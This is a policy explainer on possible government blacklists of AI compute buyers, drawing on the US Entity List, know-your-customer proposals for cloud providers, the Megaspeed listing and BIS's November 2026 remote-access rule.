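# Government blacklists of compute buyers and how chip makers and cloud providers would screen against them

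## What a list of barred compute buyers would be

A barred-buyer list for compute is a government list of people and organisations that may not obtain large amounts of computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence, or may obtain it only with a licence. Customers get compute by buying specialised chips or by renting time on chips owned by someone else, usually a cloud company. For the list to have any effect, the government would also have to require sellers to check customers against it before a large sale or rental, and to hold off if a customer is listed.

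No government keeps a list specifically of barred compute buyers. The closest is the US Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive specified US-controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods with both civilian and military uses. Most of the practical experience that a designer of a compute list could draw on comes from the Entity List and similar US lists.

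### From chip to customer

Developers need compute both to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using a huge body of data, and to run the finished model for users. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) puts the growth in training compute since 2010 at a factor of 55 million. Training and running models both rely on AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is a common reference point. The worry is about thousands of chips wired closely together. Egan and Heim thought that a few controlled chips would give China no advantage over what its developers already had.

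There are two ways to measure compute. A count of floating-point operations (FLOP) gives the total calculation a project has used. Total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure, rates the hardware by combining a chip's speed with the bit length of its operations, roughly the size of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip.

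There can be half a dozen transactions between the chip designer and the person who runs a job on the chip, and the seller could check its customer at each one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the hardware end of this chain for Nvidia.

1. The chip designer sells to server makers and other intermediaries, and sometimes straight to an end customer. A check here involves very few sellers.
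2. The server maker (Dell, Super Micro, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, for instance) builds the chips into servers and can check whoever orders them.
3. The distributor rarely deals with end customers. It works through resellers, so it can check the reseller and ask who the reseller's buyer is. Only a few distributors are large, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics.
4. The reseller may be the first seller to meet the actual buyer. Resellers are also hard to supervise, being numerous smaller firms spread around the world.
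5. The data-centre operator installs the servers and uses them or rents them out, and can check its tenants. "The operator" may be several companies: one may own the building, another the servers, and a third may control who logs in, an arrangement that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes.
6. The cloud customer may sublet. A provider that wants to know who is really using its chips has to ask about the subtenant as well.

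Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert them, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. A seller must ask questions if it sees a red flag, meaning a sign that the sale may be headed for a barred user or use, and it may not deliberately keep itself ignorant. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but tracing the chips through a foreign company requires access to its records and perhaps a visit to its premises, which may be impractical without its government's help.

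Once a chip has shipped, the seller cannot take it back or control its use. A compute provider, the company that rents compute out, bills by the hour, so it knows how much each customer uses, and it can cut a customer off at any moment. If a government added a customer to a barred-buyer list, the provider could end a rental already under way, whereas a chip seller could only stop the next shipment.

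### Four ways to restrict access

Governments can keep compute from particular users by barring named parties, approving named parties, or restricting countries or uses. Actual rules tend to combine these methods.

A bar on named parties lets everyone buy except those on the list. Honest customers hardly notice it, but its weakness is that a barred party can come back under another name. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) gives the example of Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain US electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 because the company kept renaming itself.

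An approved-buyer list reverses the default, so that only those on it may buy. A barred buyer then gains nothing by setting up a company under a new name, but every legitimate buyer has to apply and wait. The United States came close to this design in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. A company that BIS had approved as a "validated end user" could build data centres without seeking approval each time, on conditions such as keeping at least 75% of its controlled chips in the US and certain allied countries. According to Mondaq, an exception for small buyers let suppliers send any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s by the arithmetic above. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Nvidia also keeps its own private list of approved buyers.

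A country rule doesn't have to name individual buyers. US controls already restrict advanced chips for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered recipients that report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Country rules are simple to apply if customers are honest about their ownership, but they also restrict harmless firms in the listed countries and don't cover dangerous firms elsewhere.

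Restrictions on use apply to every buyer. A seller needs a licence for any goods under the EAR, however ordinary, if it knows that the buyer will use them to make chemical or biological weapons. Such restrictions are hard to apply to compute because sellers often cannot see how it is used. Egan and Heim point out that training a model and running one both take intensive computing, and that some providers offer "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

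Controls based on party, use and country overlap in practice. The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 is in form a restriction on use, but it is triggered by the country where the customer is headquartered. Suspicion about use can also lead to a listing. BIS warned in May 2025 that a foreign company might be added to the Entity List for training AI models on behalf of Chinese firms, if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. Naming parties is attractive because officials make the difficult judgement once, and thousands of sellers then only have to recognise the customer.

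### The existing US lists

BIS keeps four public lists of restricted parties, and its *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* explains what each means for an exporter. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, which has much more severe effects. A listing blocks all the party's property under US jurisdiction and generally bars US persons from dealing with the party (OFAC, 2026). The International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, publishes the Consolidated Screening List, a search tool that combines these and other lists.

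The lists are public, but counts of their entries vary by source. *BIS Entity List (EL)*, a copy kept by the data company OpenSanctions, held 3,235 records in October 2026. Thomson Reuters' *U.S. expands entity list to counter military support and trade diversion* had put the list at over 3,400 entities a year earlier, and removals or different counting could account for the drop. For the Denied Persons List, OpenSanctions' *BIS Denied Persons List (DPL)* held 1,296 records in September 2026, while its *US BIS Denied Persons List* held only 465 in December 2024. The gap has no evident explanation, so the higher number is best taken as a count of records and not of separate people and firms. OpenSanctions' *BIS Military End-Users (MEU) List* and Sanctions Checklist's *Data Sources* nearly agree on the size of the Military End-User List. The SDN List changes fastest. *Sanctions by the Numbers*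 (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted 1,764 additions to it in 2025, against 183 to the Entity List.

| List | Keeper | Whom it covers | What it forbids or requires | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Foreign companies, institutions, governments and individuals that BIS links to activities against US security or foreign policy; also some addresses | No supply of specified items under the EAR without a licence; most licence exceptions unavailable | OpenSanctions: 3,235 records, 2 October 2026 |
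| Military End-User List | BIS | Foreign parties that BIS has found to be military end users | No supply of certain specified items without a licence | OpenSanctions: 68, 24 November 2026; Sanctions Checklist: 70, 30 November 2026 |
| Denied Persons List | BIS | People and companies that have lost their export privileges, usually after an enforcement case | No part in transactions covered by the denial order; others may not deal with them in such transactions | OpenSanctions: 1,296 records, 9 September 2026 |
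| Unverified List | BIS | Parties whose legitimacy BIS could not verify | No licence exceptions; a signed statement before shipments that need no licence | Sanctions Checklist: 222, 30 November 2026 |
| SDN List | OFAC (Treasury) | Sanctioned people and organisations of any nationality | Property blocked; US persons generally may not deal with them at all | Part of the consolidated total below; CNAS: 1,764 added in 2025 |
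| Consolidated Screening List | International Trade Administration (Commerce) | Parties on eleven lists of the Commerce, State and Treasury departments | Nothing of its own; the rules of the source list apply | OpenSanctions: 24,462 entities, 24 November 2026 |

A match can mean anything from extra paperwork to a near-total ban. Even within the Entity List, the goods covered and BIS's policy on granting licences vary by entry. Sellers still have duties when screening finds no match. For example, BIS warns that the Military End-User List is not exhaustive, so exporters must judge for themselves whether an unlisted customer is a military end user.

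BIS's restrictions generally apply whenever a listed party takes part in the transaction, for example as purchaser or consignee, and not only when it is the final user. A listed reseller in the middle of a long sales chain is therefore enough to stop a shipment. The restrictions are less effective for cloud computing, because the person using the chips takes no part in their sale.

### The Egan and Heim proposal

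In 2023, a Chinese company could legally rent, over the internet, the same chips that US export controls stopped it from buying. American cloud providers did not have to verify who their customers were before giving them advanced AI compute. Egan and Heim proposed closing this gap with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the goods for.

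Egan and Heim took the model from banking. US law requires banks to identify their customers and their customers' beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Banks must also look harder at risky customers, keep monitoring them, and report suspicious activity to a Treasury bureau. Under the proposal, compute providers would do much the same for very large customers. The starting threshold would be the total FLOP used to train the then-leading models, such as GPT-4. Providers could apply it without reading anyone's data, because they already record chip-hours for billing. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers would use far less than the threshold or far more. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team anyway.

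Banks' experience also gave reasons for caution. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, and so did evasion. Customers learned to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit by splitting up transactions, which is called structuring. An AI developer might likewise divide a project among accounts or providers. The cost is also a concern, since US financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim replied that compute checks would affect only a handful of rich companies. That depends on keeping the threshold high, and lowering it to catch structuring would bring in many more customers.

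Under the proposal, providers would report to the government any customer who fitted a "high-risk" profile, which might include a place on the Entity List or SDN List, strong ties to a country of concern, or unclear funding. They would refuse service only to Entity List parties without a licence, and only above the threshold. This restriction would require a change to the EAR, which Egan and Heim recommended. They did not propose restricting anyone else, preferring to use the reports to identify where further limits were needed.

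Egan and Heim chose that restraint deliberately. A bill before Congress in July 2023 would have barred support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau, and they opposed such a blanket ban. They argued that it would be difficult to enforce and that American cloud and chip companies would lose market share while China built up its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They also argued that renting compute to a questionable customer is safer than selling it chips, because the provider can see how much compute the customer uses and can stop at once. This is a persuasive reason to prefer renting to selling, but a weaker reason to allow access at all, because cutting a customer off does not take back a model it has already trained. The case for access therefore depends largely on whether anyone would spot a dangerous customer before its training run ended.

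Parts of the paper are now out of date. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice. The rule covers large-scale remote access by any company headquartered in China, listed or not. The US government has therefore gone well past what Egan and Heim recommended for Chinese customers, though it requires a licence above a threshold rather than imposing a blanket ban. Their own threshold is also dated. They assumed that training compute would double every six to twelve months. At that pace it would grow by a factor of 8 to 64 in three years, and a limit set at GPT-4's level would no longer single out a few frontier developers. They foresaw this and wanted regular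 reviews.

### What a dedicated list would add

A list of barred compute buyers would most clearly add a ban on renting compute to named parties. BIS's new rule depends on where a company or its owners are, while the Entity List names particular parties but restricts the supply of goods. In 2025 BIS put five entities based in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India on the Entity List for breaching controls and sanctions on Russia, according to CNAS. None of these countries is under a US arms embargo. If such a company has no owner in an embargoed country, the Entity List stops it from buying H100s, but neither the list nor the new rule clearly stops it from renting them.

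A dedicated list could also include domestic buyers. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) define the Entity List as a list of foreign entities. The Denied Persons List does include people and companies inside the United States, as the University of Northern Iowa's *Export Controls* notes, but the penalty concerns exports, and moving a server from a Texas warehouse to a Texas data centre is not an export. The SDN List comes closest in reach, because US persons may not deal with a listed party in any way, including through cloud contracts. But officials who wanted only to stop a reckless AI developer from getting ten thousand chips would also have to freeze its bank accounts, and would first have to fit the case to sanctions law, whose programmes deal with matters like terrorism and drug trafficking.

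Finally, a dedicated list could give every seller in the chain the same names and the same rule, under which a listed customer would need a licence to buy or rent compute above a stated amount. At present, a chip distributor that finds a customer on the Consolidated Screening List has to work out which of the eleven lists in the *Consolidated Screening List API* (2025) produced the match, and then what that listing means for the product. A cloud provider may reach a different answer about the same customer because it rents out compute and does not ship chips. The other lists would stay in force and sellers would still have to check them, which would limit the work saved.

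## Deciding who goes on the list

Officials who run a blacklist need a legal test for listing a buyer and a procedure for applying it. The Entity List already has both and can serve as a model. In November 2026, BIS used the list against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had become a very large buyer of Nvidia chips, and the case revealed some weaknesses in the procedure.

### The legal test

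Under section 744.11 of the EAR, BIS may list a foreign party if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The wording is the same in BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, from December 2024, and in eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations as of July 2026. Officials need specific facts, but they don't have to prove that anyone broke the law, and they can list a company with a clean record if it poses a significant risk.

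The regulation gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing:

- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening the armed forces of a government that the State Department has designated a sponsor of terrorism, or its ability to support terrorism;
- making, supplying or servicing conventional weapons against US interests, or helping others to do so;
- preventing an end-use check, in which officials confirm where goods went and who is using them;
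- behaving in a way that risks a breach of the EAR, if the reviewing committee believes that examining the party's purchases in advance would help to prevent one.

The last example best fits a company suspected of passing chips on to barred users. Officials can also act on grounds other than the five examples, and under the regulation, protecting human rights is a foreign policy interest. None of the examples concerns AI safety.

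A company can pose a "significant risk" through no fault of its own. If its government keeps blocking end-use checks, BIS cannot tell whether the company is complying, and may list it for that reason. The grounds for listing were much narrower when BIS first published the list in 1997 to flag parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A rule from BIS (2008) expanded the grounds.

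### Who votes

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members are the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. This copy of the regulation, checked in August 2026, lists no amendment since September 2024.

1. Any member agency can propose a name to the chair, who comes from Commerce.
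2. The chair circulates the proposal. The committee must then vote within 30 days, unless every member agrees to wait.
3. A majority is enough to add the party. The committee also settles which goods will need a licence, whether any licence exceptions remain and how BIS will treat applications.
4. An agency that dislikes the result can take it to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. A case also moves up a level if the deadline passes without a majority.
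5. BIS drafts the new entry and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The final decision counts as clearance from every member, so the losing side cannot hold up publication with another round of review.

Removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so one agency can keep a company on the list unless the others escalate the case and win. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must be unanimous to approve a buyer as a validated end user, but needs only a majority to remove one. Both procedures make it easier to restrict a buyer than to give it access.

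BIS can also restrict a party without publishing its name. It sends selected exporters an "is informed" notice telling them they now need a licence to supply that party. One basis for a notice is the same reasonable-cause test used for public listings. BIS can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. However, a seller who gets no notice has no way of knowing about the restriction.

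Neither section 744.11 nor the committee's procedure prescribes what evidence the members must see. The Megaspeed case gives some idea of what BIS collects.

### Megaspeed, from inquiry to listing

Most of the dates come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The two departments issued it on 16 November, and the Justice Department's posting is dated 17 November. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* adds the Singaporean side.

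| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry after its monitoring for chip diversion turns up suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs service begin their own investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its private "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check on site and interview the chief executive |
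| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice issue their joint statement |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the listing of Megaspeed and six other companies |

By the time of the listing, BIS had monitoring data, had visited Megaspeed, and could ask Nvidia for its sales records. Bloomberg had also used trade records to estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025, which it said made Megaspeed the largest buyer in South-East Asia.

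In its Federal Register notice, BIS said the seven companies pose a "significant risk" of being or becoming involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not assert that a diversion had taken place or identify any diverted chips. Suppliers now need a licence to provide the companies with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS make such additions without advance notice or public comment. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) explains that the listing took effect when the notice went on public inspection, two days before its scheduled publication on 25 November.

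The other six companies are Megaspeed's parent Swiftdata, three affiliates that BIS listed under Malaysia (Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International), a Thai subsidiary, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. The Straits Times reported that Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. BIS had to name the subsidiaries one by one because it has suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would otherwise extend a listing to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed parties.

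Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. The Justice Department has not charged the company, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The joint statement mentions seventeen people charged with smuggling semiconductors, but in six other investigations.

The Singaporean inquiry concerns possible false declarations made when buying servers. Police and prosecutors found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations, and said they had received limited information from the US and other countries. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

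### Why the listing took so long

About seventeen months passed between the end-use check and the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce. He said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell also accused Commerce, in a letter of 15 November, of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings.

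Under the formal procedure, Commerce cannot block a listing by itself. If the Treasury had a seat for this case, State, Defense and the Treasury held three of the five votes. (The Trade Representative has none.) Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have held only two of four, but a deadlock would have sent the case up a level. Either way, the departments that wanted a listing could have forced a decision once the chair circulated a proposal. But the procedure sets no deadline for circulating one, so "the pen" may have meant the chair's power to delay. The departments may instead have lobbied Commerce without making a formal proposal, or the committee may have agreed unanimously to wait. The joint statement from Commerce and Justice does not mention the Entity List.

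Trade policy is the most likely reason for the delay. BIS had stopped adding anyone to the list after the round described in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which took effect on 8 October 2025 and covered 26 entities and three addresses in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Koren and Spicher calculate that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, it would have made about eleven more rounds before it listed Megaspeed. They link the pause to the October 2025 summit in Busan between presidents Trump and Xi, after which Commerce held back export-control actions affecting China. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was being careful not to upset China.

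The criminal investigation might also have been a reason to delay listing Megaspeed. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. But a listing would hardly have alerted Megaspeed, because agents had already visited its premises and Nvidia had already stopped supplying it.

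Nvidia's own ban was a poor substitute for a listing because it bound only Nvidia. A server maker or reseller checking the government's lists would not have found Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025 and has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. Bloomberg's import figures run five months past the ban but don't show how much arrived after it, so they can't confirm or refute his claim. BIS could also have sent "is informed" notices to the main chip and server companies, but the joint statement doesn't mention any.

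Senators have proposed two bills to speed up listing decisions. Senator Pete Ricketts's MEGA Act would have immediately restricted Megaspeed, including through a licence requirement with a presumption of denial, and given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). Megaspeed was listed within days of the proposal, before the bill could pass. The bill would not have sped up decisions about any other company. S. 4840, which two senators introduced in June 2026, aims to speed up decisions on all proposed changes to the list, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026).

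The MEGA Act's interim bar and short deadline would suit a dedicated compute list. Officials could stop deliveries while they examined the evidence, and the company would soon get an answer. The deadline should run from the day an agency makes its proposal, so that the chair cannot delay the vote by holding on to the paperwork.

### The missing footnote

Some Entity List entries carry a mark called Footnote 4, which extends the licence requirement to certain goods made abroad with US technology. BIS had used it for Chinese companies that it listed over their access to advanced AI chips, but did not use it for Megaspeed or the other six. McGuire argued that the listing would therefore do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia chips, because most of those chips are made in Taiwan.

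BIS rejected this reading. Its officials said a separate rule already puts advanced chips under US jurisdiction wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* identifies it as the Advanced Computing rule in section 734.9(h) of the EAR, whose worldwide scope BIS kept when it amended the regulations in November 2026. The listing covers everything subject to the EAR, so it covers a Taiwanese-made chip if that rule makes the chip subject to the EAR.

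BIS has the stronger argument on advanced chips. The listing is also stricter than the new country rule for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, because a listed company faces a presumption of denial, while BIS considers licence applications under the country rule case by case. McGuire's objection is more persuasive for other equipment, because without Footnote 4, Megaspeed may still be able to buy some foreign-made networking chips and lower-performance AI processors. It is unclear whether BIS meant to leave that gap.

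A dedicated list could avoid such disputes by stating that its limit applies wherever the hardware was made. The US would still need other governments' help to enforce this abroad. Malaysia's trade ministry has gone further than the US listing in one respect, by saying it would advise data-centre operators not to provide space, infrastructure or services to any of the seven companies.

### Past conduct or predicted risk

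A dedicated list could cover only parties that have broken a rule, or also those that officials expect to break one. The Entity List covers both. The main argument for listing parties before they break a rule is that investigations are slow and nobody can recall a chip after delivery. Commerce opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and two years later prosecutors had charged no one at the company, so a list that required a conviction still could not include it.

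A company listed for what it might do cannot easily disprove the forecast, whereas it could answer an accusation about a past shipment with its records. Acting on risk also makes it tempting to list a company for its business ties. Alibaba, for example, calls the listing of Apex erroneous and says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

One compromise would be to let officials list a party on risk alone for a limited period, perhaps a year. The entry would then lapse unless they had found evidence of misconduct or could show that the risk remained. The deadline would put some pressure on investigators to finish. Officials would need the power to renew a listing, because a buyer might otherwise wait it out.

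The case for acting early is weaker for rentals, because the provider can end them. But a very large rental may deserve the same treatment as a sale if the customer could finish training a dangerous model within weeks.

### Foreign and domestic buyers

Section 744.11 expressly prohibits BIS from using it to list a US person. Barring domestic buyers from compute would therefore require new legal authority, presumably an Act of Congress.

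The argument for seeking authority to list American buyers is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous if it is trained in the United States. A barred foreign group could also get around a list of foreign parties by setting up an American company and using the chips inside the country. Some of these arrangements would violate existing laws against fraud and sanctions evasion, but a seller that screened only for foreign names could miss them.

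The main objection to listing American companies and citizens is the power it would give officials. They could shut down an American AI company by denying it compute, and an administration might be tempted to use that power against a critic or a favoured firm's competitor. Americans also have a constitutional right to due process, and the Entity List's procedure would be hard to defend against a challenge on those grounds, because the committee hears no argument from the party before it votes and the published reason may be as brief as the "significant risk" in the Megaspeed notice.

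If Congress did include domestic buyers, the Denied Persons List would be a better model because it is based on enforcement cases. A domestic entry could likewise require a proven violation and a hearing, with a short emergency bar for urgent cases. Listing a domestic buyer would then take longer than listing a foreign one, but fewer domestic cases should need speed, since American investigators can demand records from domestic companies without asking a foreign government for help.

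### People or organisations

BIS can list individuals as well as companies, research institutions and government bodies, as FreightWaves' *BIS adds 12 to Entity List* explains. All seven names in the Megaspeed notice are companies.

Organisations are the natural targets for a compute list, because hardly anyone buys thousands of chips in their own name. But companies are easy to replace. Megaspeed was called 7Road International until 2023, and one person is the registered director of both Megaspeed and its parent. If the people behind a barred company can open another one next month, listing them personally saves officials from having to identify and list each new company.

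If the list named individuals, a cloud provider would need to know whether it could still serve a university that employed a listed engineer, or a company in which a listed investor held 5%. Sellers would also wrongly flag more customers, because people share names far more often than companies do. These problems would be manageable if the list included only people who control a barred organisation or have bought compute for one, and if a listing affected a customer only when the listed person owned it, ran it or acted for it in the purchase.

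### Security threats or safety breaches

The Entity List exists to protect national security and foreign policy. A compute list could also be used to stop developers that break AI safety rules, for instance by training a very large model without legally required tests. BIS might already be able to list a foreign developer for this, since the five examples in section 744.11 are only illustrations. It would have to argue that the developer's carelessness threatened US security or foreign policy, which would be easier if the model helped with weapons than if the developer had only skipped a test.

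Denying compute is an unusually direct remedy for unsafe development. A rich developer might simply pay a fine and carry on, but it cannot train a large model without chips. Denying compute would also work against a developer in a country with weak AI laws, as long as US controls covered its suppliers.

There are good reasons to keep the two purposes apart, however. Listing a developer on safety grounds requires a binding rule that the developer could have known about, and someone competent to decide whether the developer broke it. The End-User Review Committee was set up to decide other questions. A complete bar would also be too harsh for many breaches, such as a late report. The history of the Entity List suggests that the grounds for listing will widen over time, so a loosely worded safety ground could come to cover things Congress never intended.

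A government could give safety breaches their own category on the list. A technical regulator would decide whether a developer had committed a breach, only serious or repeated breaches would lead to listing, and the developer would come off the list once it had fixed the problem.

### Listings as bargaining chips

A president may have legitimate reasons to hold back a listing. The damage to talks with another country could outweigh the benefit of stopping one buyer, and the Entity List's test refers to foreign policy interests. Concessions over listings may also be useful in a negotiation.

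When officials stop adding names to the list, sellers can no longer treat a name's absence as a sign that officials have found no problem. Koren and Spicher warn that such a list also gradually stops covering procurement networks that keep changing their middlemen. A listed company may also conclude that its best way off the list is to have its government ask for its removal in trade talks. Other countries will be less willing to enforce entries that they expect Washington to remove in a trade deal.

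No voting rule can prevent this entirely, because the President has the final say in the committee's disputes. But Congress could make it harder to do quietly. It could limit the grounds for a compute list to specific dangers rather than foreign policy in general, and require the committee to report how many proposals had waited longer than 30 days. It could also require officials to list every party that met the test, so that a president who wanted to make an exception would have to approve a licence for that party and report it to Congress.

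## Setting which sales and rentals must be screened

No single US rule sets out when sellers of compute must check a customer against a list. Chip sellers have a general duty not to knowingly supply barred users. Compute providers had few duties under export law until 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule on remote access took effect. That rule has a size threshold that could also be used for list-based screening, though the rule itself does not use a list of names.

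### What a seller is supposed to know

Many of the EAR's restrictions on users and uses depend on the seller's "knowledge". Under the EAR's definition, a seller has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that a buyer will pass chips to a barred company, even without proof. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller knowingly ignored facts or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS's customer guidance calls this avoidance "self-blinding" and gives the example of a firm that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

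The same guidance lets a seller take the buyer's word if nothing about the order looks suspicious and no specific rule requires more. A smuggler with a plausible company and a data-centre lease can therefore satisfy an honest seller. A published list helps a little, because a seller would struggle to claim it didn't know a name it could easily have looked up. But the list doesn't require the seller to find out who is behind an unlisted buyer.

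### How the controls reached rented computing

For years, what a cloud provider knew about its customer made little difference to whether it needed a licence. BIS advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR, and repeated that advice in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that advice, a provider in Malaysia could knowingly rent computing time to a Chinese customer without needing a licence.

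In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under emergency powers, rather than the EAR, that would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could have ordered providers to close or restrict the accounts of particular foreign persons, a power close to keeping a list of barred renters. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the proposal. President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting duties, and the proposal appears not to have been finalised since.

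In May 2025, BIS went back to using its existing powers when it warned about training models for Chinese firms. The warning covered only military and weapons uses, so a provider could keep renting to an ordinary Chinese internet company.

In January 2026, BIS made safeguards against unauthorised remote access a condition of selling chips to China itself. It had previously presumed that it would deny such sales, but under the new policy it considers them case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Pillsbury, a law firm, gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps the volume at 50% of US sales of the product and requires the Chinese recipient to check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

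Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to chips through the cloud. The House passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026, Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It had not become law by 18 November, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. WilmerHale points out that BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority, and then issued its own rule without the bill.

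### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means that it already binds companies while BIS takes comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. Its main provision is a new section 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier needs a licence under that section if all of these conditions hold:

1. The goods are advanced AI chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology.
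2. They are going to a data centre outside the United States.
3. The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power.
4. The access is "to or for" a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA counts 22 such countries, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
5. The supplier has "knowledge" of all this.

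A supplier needs a licence for a shipment of any size, even one replacement server, if the data centre already rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. BIS will review applications case by case.

A provider cannot get under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several sites if those sites are "linked", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether a provider must also add up the capacity that different customers rent. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that covered companies receive at a site. On that reading, twenty unrelated Chinese firms renting 50 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit. The National Law Review (2026) refers to access for "a company", and BIS's explanation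 uses both the singular and the plural. BIS should settle this in the final version, because a provider with many small Chinese customers would have very different duties under the two readings.

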